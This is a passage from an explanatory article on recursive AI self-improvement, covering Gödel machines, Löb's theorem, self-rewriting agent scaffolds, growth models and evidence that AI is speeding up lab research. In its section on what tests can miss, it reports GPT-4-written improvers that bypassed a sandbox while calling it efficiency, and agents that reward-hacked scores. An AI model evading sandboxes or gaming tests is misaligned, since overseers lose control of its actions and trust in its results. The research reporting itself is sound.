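As soon as the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. It can also replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better under the old one. Omohundro later predicted that self-improving systems in general would protect their goals in this way.

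The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. If a rewrite takes a moment to install and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile over a long lifetime, whatever the exact numbers.

A machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching, so the comparison includes better rewrites it might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but rule out another that the machine would otherwise find tomorrow, which would raise it to 130. Keeping the code is then better, and a machine with true axioms can't prove that the first rewrite is better. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal given its axioms and resources.

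He also calls the machine "self-aware" in the technical sense that it can inspect and change all of its own behaviour. That would be a far more complete self-model than any researchers have found in a language model. But the programmer writes it into the axioms, so it doesn't emerge from training.

The machine remains a theoretical design mainly because useful proofs are so hard to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that depends on its length. If the right program has 20 instructions and the language offers 50 to choose from, the search may take about 50²⁰, or 10³⁴, times as long as running that program alone. The machine could speed up its search, but only after the slow search had found a proof that the change was worthwhile. Schmidhuber left open which theorems a programmer should supply at the start to make the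 machine practical.

Such proofs are also difficult in the real world. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect of giving a coding agent a new testing tool depends heavily on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, even though the tool might seem certain to help. No practical set of axioms covers the task or the model's training.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

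Unlimited computing power would still leave a logical problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider a machine that must decide whether to turn itself into a successor. The successor will depart from a safe default action only if it proves, in a formal system *T*, that another action is at least as good. To approve the successor without checking all its future decisions, the machine needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. With □φ standing for "*T* proves φ", it must prove, for every relevant statement φ,

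$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

If the machine also reasons in *T*, Löb's theorem applies. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem as follows: if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. So unless the machine can already prove φ, it can't prove that a proof of φ would be trustworthy. When φ is "0 = 1", □φ → φ is equivalent to the statement that *T* is consistent, so if *T* could prove its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true.

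Suppose the successor will choose a patient's medicine after seeing test results that don't exist yet, and will replace the standard drug only if it proves another is at least as good. A human engineer who trusts *T* would call this safe, but the machine can't, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does. To show that the successor is safe, the machine would have to work out the right choice for every possible test result in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

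Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their draft, uses "tiling" for agents that approve of building very similar agents, which in turn approve of building others, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines. The machine can't prove that a successor using the same proof system is reliable. It also can't rule out that its own system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, so an unchanged machine might happen to "prove" that the best possible action is good and then take it. The machine therefore can't show that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

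Simply adding an axiom that the successor's reasoning is sound makes *T* inconsistent, and it can justify terrible decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button eventually. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it later, so waiting looks fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

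One partial solution uses a series of ever weaker systems, each able to prove that the next is trustworthy. A machine that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Another solution allows any number of rewrites by using an infinite series of systems that trust one another only about certain statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time *t*". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

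Löb's theorem limits what a machine can be certain of, but it doesn't show that the machine can't improve. Engineers replace software every day after testing the new version, without proving that everything it does is right.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this approach to a scaffold. Their "improver" is a short program that takes in some code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, they could give it its own code to improve:

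$$I_t = I_{t-1}\left(\hat u,\, I_{t-1},\, L\right)$$

*I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by the average quality of its solutions to other tasks. In the main experiment, the task was to work out from examples, some with wrong labels, which bits of a ten-bit string determine its label.

Average performance on new instances of the task rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, where only three of 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. An improver that GPT-4 had rewritten beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. Its score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. Some of GPT-4's ideas resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after its training data ended.

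Zelikman and colleagues call this "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model itself never changed. They add that an improver that gets better at other tasks does not necessarily get better at improving itself, so a later round can undo an earlier gain.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent rewrote its own code. The agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and code that let the model run commands and edit files. In every round, an outer program picked an agent from an archive. The agent read the logs of its performance on a benchmark, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. If the new version ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

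After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were sensible engineering. The best agents could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task before having a model choose among them. The changes also worked with other language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench in the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one.

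The archive helps because a bad change can be a step towards a good one. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents. A version of the system that always edited its latest agent did worse overall, because a bad edit could weaken the agent that had to make the next edit.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. It improved quickly at first but soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is the best evidence in the study that the editing got better along with the coding. It doesn't show that improvement accelerated. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

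In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. Later systems improved such rules or made more of the process editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. An agent that scores 35 per cent but whose descendants average 45 can therefore be a better parent than one that scores 40 but has weaker descendants. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

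*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by putting the agent that performs tasks and the agent that edits it into one program, so an edit can change how the system makes later edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that such systems have made gains in several domains. But a system that can edit its editing procedure won't necessarily improve it. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict test for recursive self-improvement, in which the changed procedure must produce a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old one. The paper finds few systems that change the procedure at all.

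### What a test can miss

Systems that rely on tests can exploit mistakes in those tests. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, a rewritten improver returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an accuracy score of over 1,000 per cent. In another, 42 of 10,000 improvers written by GPT-4 contained code that bypassed a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs safely. Comments in the code typically described this as a way to improve efficiency. A warning in the prompt did not make such code less common.

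*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can always be right about whether a rewrite is an improvement. For any such test, a program can be written that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. A test that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible.

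Real tests avoid this result by limiting how long a program may run and how many rewrites they consider. Moser and colleagues show that checking every candidate then works perfectly, but only for the score the test measures. They construct a series of rewrites that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. For example, an agent tested only on one-hour tasks could get slightly better at them with every rewrite while getting much worse at tasks that take a day. Sakana AI, a company that helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, lists changes that "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the problems it has seen in two years of such work.

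### AIDE²

The system in Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, is partly designed to deal with this problem. Its name is AIDE², and its two loops work at different levels. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a small machine-learning model. It keeps editing the code until it has spent a fixed budget, then hands in one solution. The agent sees only a public score, while its grade comes from private data:

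$$g(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\text{priv}}_t(\hat{x}_t)$$

where *x̂_t* is the solution that agent *a* hands in for task *t*, *r*^priv is its private score and *T* is the number of tasks. These cover machine learning, competition-style optimisation problems and the design of scaffolds for other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents' code and grades and rewrites the best one so far. The new version replaces it only if it gets a higher grade. The fixed budget means that an agent can't raise its grade simply by spending more money.

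The first research agent was a pared-down version of an existing one. The outer agent, which was also the baseline, was a commercial research agent that Weco AI had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749, so about three fifths of the gain only brought the pared-down agent level with it. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

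These grades are noisy, so picking the highest of many tends to favour lucky ones. If 99 rewrites were all equally good and the grades had a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest grade would still be about 0.025 too high. Results on tasks not used in the selection are therefore more informative.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. Forecasting is the most interesting case because the selection tasks included nothing like it. In all three attempts, the final agent found the same family of changes to a physics-based weather model, while the human-built agent found a comparable solution at most once. But later rewrites didn't help on every benchmark, since the agent from step 47 did better than the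 final one on two of them.

The final agent also cheated less. The researchers asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, then put the programs into real training code to see whether the speed-up survived. Agents "reward hacked", meaning they raised the visible score without a matching real benefit, in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent) at the start of the run and 12 (32 per cent) at the end. The human-built agent did so in 15 (39 per cent). The fall during the run is substantial, but the final agent's advantage over the human-built one is only three cases.

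Nobody had selected for this, and the researchers did not identify which rewrites caused it. One candidate is a new instruction in every coding prompt, which reminds the model that it will be scored on hidden data and should prefer solutions that generalise. Another rewrite fixed a scoring script in which one failed test case made all the others crash.

Most of the other changes concerned search and memory. The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on the best solution. It reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts between seven and about 50 times shorter. Some changes had no effect, including a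 rule meant to avoid solutions with lucky high scores, which never changed the solution the agent chose.

The language models' weights, the tests, the budgets and the outer loop's rule for choosing the best agent all stayed fixed throughout. The human-built agent proposed every rewrite in the main run, so the research agents got better while the agent improving them stayed the same. The main run therefore doesn't meet the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement.

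The researchers then ran what they call an ignition test, in which they put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent over three runs of 50 steps each. Both started from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. A research agent can therefore improve without clearly getting better at improving other research agents. Gains also don't always continue from round to round. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data for other models over five rounds, and the best round was not the last in seven of nine set-ups.

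### Emergent and engineered self-improvement

Whether self-improvement can emerge from a simple objective depends partly on what starts it. In all of these systems, people did.

| System | What starts a rewrite | What the system can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | A search for useful rewrites that the programmer builds in | The hardware's basic operations and the limits of proof |
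| Self-Taught Optimizer | A program that gives the improver its own code | The language model and the scoring function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A program that picks an agent and has it add a feature to itself | The language model, the benchmarks and the rules of the archive |
| AIDE² | An outer loop whose purpose is to rewrite the best agent so far | The language models, the tests, the budgets and the selection rule |

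The Gödel machine comes closest to improving itself in pursuit of its own goal, because it rewrites its code only when doing so increases its utility. But its programmer built in the search for rewrites. Hyperagents can change how they modify themselves, but only within a loop that people designed. Live-SWE-Agent looks more spontaneous because it changes its tools during ordinary work, but its developers built it to do so.

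The language models in these systems had already learned to read code, find weaknesses and write repairs through general training on text and rewards. Zelikman and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 which search methods to try, and nobody told AIDE² to shorten its prompts. Much of the ability to improve a scaffold therefore emerged from simple objectives, but people decided to use it for self-improvement.

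This makes the missing-step objection less reassuring. If the missing step is a drive to improve, a developer can replace it with a short program that runs the self-improvement loop. The objection is stronger if the missing step is the ability to keep making the improver better, which the ignition test did not demonstrate.

Researchers could test for emergent self-improvement more directly by giving an agent a queue of ordinary tasks and permission to edit its own scaffold, without mentioning self-improvement, and varying the length of the queue. In the earlier example, the upgrade is worthwhile only if more than 40 task slots remain. If an agent facing a similar tradeoff improved its scaffold with 100 slots left but not with 20, that would be good evidence that it chose self-improvement as a means to finish its work. If it edited its scaffold equally often in both cases, it might only be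 repeating a habit from training.

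## AI systems speeding up AI research

AIDE² could rewrite only a scaffold. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs a much wider improvement loop. Its researchers use the current model to write training code, run experiments and find bugs, then use the results to build the next model, which they put to the same work. If the whole laboratory, people and models together, is treated as the system that improves itself, the question is how much sooner a better model lets it build the next one. That question doesn't depend on how much a model must do alone before its work counts as self-improvement.

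### A growth model for a laboratory

The simplest model has two quantities. *S* is the quality of the laboratory's software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and *R* is all the research it has done so far. Leaving out constants that only set the units,

$$S=R^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=S$$

The first equation describes how research improves software. If *r* is 1, doubling cumulative research doubles software quality, *S*. If *r* is 0.5, the laboratory has to quadruple its cumulative research to double *S*, because good ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, the speed of research is proportional to software quality, while the numbers of people and chips stay the same.

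Together, the equations make the time to double *S* proportional to *S* to the power 1/*r* − 1, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take the following times.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | Equally long | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
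| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total stays below about 41 months, however many doublings there are. Under the formula, software quality would become infinite in under four years. No laboratory could achieve that, so the formula is only useful for the first few doublings.

A machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. In the first row, better software always means faster research, yet progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the software's ability to find them. A real laboratory can hide this slowdown for years by hiring people and buying chips.

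### Estimates of *r*

The most careful recent attempt to put numbers into such a model is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. (Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.) They measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. If growth has been steady, the counterpart of *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

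$$r\approx\frac{g_A}{g_R}\approx\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3}=1$$

Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and computing power that laboratories use for experiments. That puts *r* on the border between progress slowing down and speeding up.

The estimate is too rough to show which side of the border *r* falls on. Other studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite put the yearly gain in frontier efficiency anywhere from 2.5 to 10 times, partly because some count only pretraining and others count all of development. If research effort tripled in each case, *r* could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1. The growth of effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left computing power for such agents out of their estimate because nobody outside the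 laboratories knows how much they spend on it. Including it would lower *r*.

The simple model also assumes that software twice as good does research twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two further numbers. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. If each extra point raises research productivity by a fraction *u*, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips when

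$$r\times 6.5\times u>1$$

With *r* at 1, each point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive for the feedback to sustain itself. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, so the product is about 0.6 and the feedback would fade if it ran on its own. Each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last. But if *r* were 2.1, the threshold would be only 7 per cent, and laboratories would already exceed it.

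Cunningham and colleagues also think that the 9 per cent has been rising. In a note about the paper for METR (2026), two of them list several reasons why an acceleration might fade. They find none overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Tasks that AI can't speed up

One reason for a fizzle is that some parts of the work may stay slow. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

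$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose AI can help with work that takes up 80 per cent of the time in a research project. Making that work 10 times as fast speeds up the project 3.6 times, and making it 1,000 times as fast speeds it up 4.98 times. The speedup can never reach 5 times, because the other 20 per cent still takes as long as before. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its models now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

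Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's code. If tasks other than coding took half of engineers' time and were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double code output. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. So either the other tasks are not a strict bottleneck, or much of the extra code is work that nobody would have bothered with before, and probably both are true. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that its models now do long-postponed cleanup that would otherwise not have happened.

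Experiments are another possible bottleneck, since a laboratory has to test most ideas on a limited supply of chips. It could partly make up for scarce chips by choosing its experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this substitution of labour for computing power as one of two necessary conditions for an explosion. The other is that self-improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The paper's baseline estimate is that labour can replace computing power fairly easily, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on this inconclusive.

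Progress can also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that one free, the total cost falls only by half. Or suppose a program uses the chips at half their maximum speed. The next version can be at most twice as fast, however good it is.

Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from any one generation of models, but the limit rises when AI learns to do another part of the job. If the next model can help with 95 per cent of the project instead of 80, the maximum speed-up rises from fivefold to twentyfold.

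### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about a real laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

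METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

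The scores leave some doubt about both the size and the shape of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one can make a case from public models alone for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Mythos belongs to a new and larger family of models, so part of the gain may come from size and would not recur every year.

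METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power is not the explanation, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

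Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's assessment. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include METR's analysis of several bottlenecks. METR was free to share its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

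Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it may have had a lot to gain from an impression of rapid progress. However, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than theirs.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Some of the progress in AI comes from using more chips for training, which AI's help with research doesn't affect. If chips and software normally contribute half each, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

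$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 3=2$$

Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments hasn't changed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so going three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times as much. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so she puts the multiple needed today at about 10. This multiple refers to researchers doing everything ten times as fast, since a team ten times as large would get much less done per person.

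She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match is encouraging, but such reports are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic has a similar reservation about its March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median answer was a fourfold gain in output.

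A doubled pace of research doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself, because useful tools can speed up research once without changing *r*. Stronger evidence would be a pace that keeps rising while the numbers of people and chips grow no faster than before. One year of scores is too short a record to show that.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

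Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

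At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets the policy and METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company can meet the threshold before any doubling has happened.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. The agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Results vary widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing complex code for running finished models.

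Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the average success rate depends on those choices as well as on the agents' ability. If researchers start handing over harder work, the success rate can fall even as the agents improve. The results are also uneven across tasks, and by Amdahl's law, the tasks at which agents still fail will limit how much research speeds up overall.

In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

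### Research questions without an answer key

Most of these measures have the same weakness. They cover tasks with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models for exactly such tasks. They therefore can't answer Salvaggio's objection that self-improvement also needs other abilities, such as judging when to abandon an approach. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a gap too. In one version of their model, AI gets steadily better at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities fall behind. (Even the tests with checkable answers are running short of difficulty, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, note in their title.)

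*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of open-ended research. The test used the central questions of two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made public. One was how to control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors and the open web. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

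Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing four rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses were also good and resembled the human teams' early ideas. The agents went wrong when a hypothesis ran into difficulty. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days writing a paper to argue that no such method could work, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

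The agents also made little use of good advice from AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent never recommended accepting their drafts, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left. This looks like the generation-verification gap that makes self-training possible. But both papers were bad, so these cases don't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

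After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' scaffold so that the same failures would not happen again. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems. AIDE² did much better at rewriting scaffolds, but it had a numerical grade that showed which rewrites worked.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will come soon, a view they disclose. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and scaffold doesn't explain them. But stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's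 best model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Other tests from 2026 suggest a related weakness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which teams of agents did worse than their best member and others in which agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do.

### Whether judgement is the missing step

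Anthropic's first reply to the objection about judgement is that models' judgement is improving along with their other abilities. Its researchers collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had made a poor choice, showed a model only what had happened up to then, and asked it for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the person had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64 per cent. But at 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

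In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. Here the agents designed the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents worked for a long time on an open problem both in this experiment and in the case of the unpublished papers, but the ones that succeeded had a score to improve.

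Anthropic's second reply is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from brilliant ideas, and that agents do this work well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended research of the kind they tested.

Salvaggio's question about the "self" is harder to answer for anyone who expects AI systems to improve themselves without people. He draws on a technical paper that treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. Copies of one model are a poor source of such a signal, because they tend to make the same choices. This is less of a problem in today's laboratories, where people supply the judgement and much of the variety, so the "self" that improves includes them. METR's estimate concerns a company full of researchers, so his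 argument doesn't count against the estimate itself, only against treating it as evidence that the models could carry on without those researchers.

Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if its models never acquired good research judgement, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions, which is only a few per cent of the work. Amdahl's law limits how far this can go. If setting directions is 5 per cent of the work and stays at human speed, research can become at most 20 times as fast. The acceleration would then stop until somebody hired more people with good judgement or automated the judgement itself. But a laboratory at that limit, with enough chips for its experiments, would do 20 years of research at the old pace in one year.

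## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly even when research was moving at its ordinary pace. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for instance, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion weights. If abilities generally appear this way, smooth progress so far is a poor guide to what the next model can do, and a model's ability to direct its own improvement could also appear suddenly.

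### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is scored as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

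| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When accuracy per token rises by about a quarter, from 0.80 to 0.99, the score for whole answers rises more than eightfold. The model in the first row gets half its tokens right, but it would probably answer none of the questions on a 100-question test correctly. Longer answers make the rise later and steeper. With 100 tokens, an accuracy of 0.95 per token gives a score of 0.6 per cent, and 0.99 gives 37 per cent.

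Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes would turn each answer into the correct one, and the jump became a fairly smooth rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match. The other gives full marks if the right option is the model's most probable choice and nothing otherwise. The team could also make image networks look as if they had emergent abilities by choosing a suitably harsh score. (Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match could hide gradual progress, though they doubted that it explained every case.)

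The reply explains why the curve is steep, but the steep curve can still be the right one to look at. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run. The calculation for the ten-token answer also applies to an agent that has to get ten steps right in a row, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can make an agent that was too unreliable to be useful good enough to run unattended, which is a sudden change for its users. The reply does suggest that people might see such a change coming, provided that somebody had measured accuracy per step beforehand and knew how many steps the job needed.

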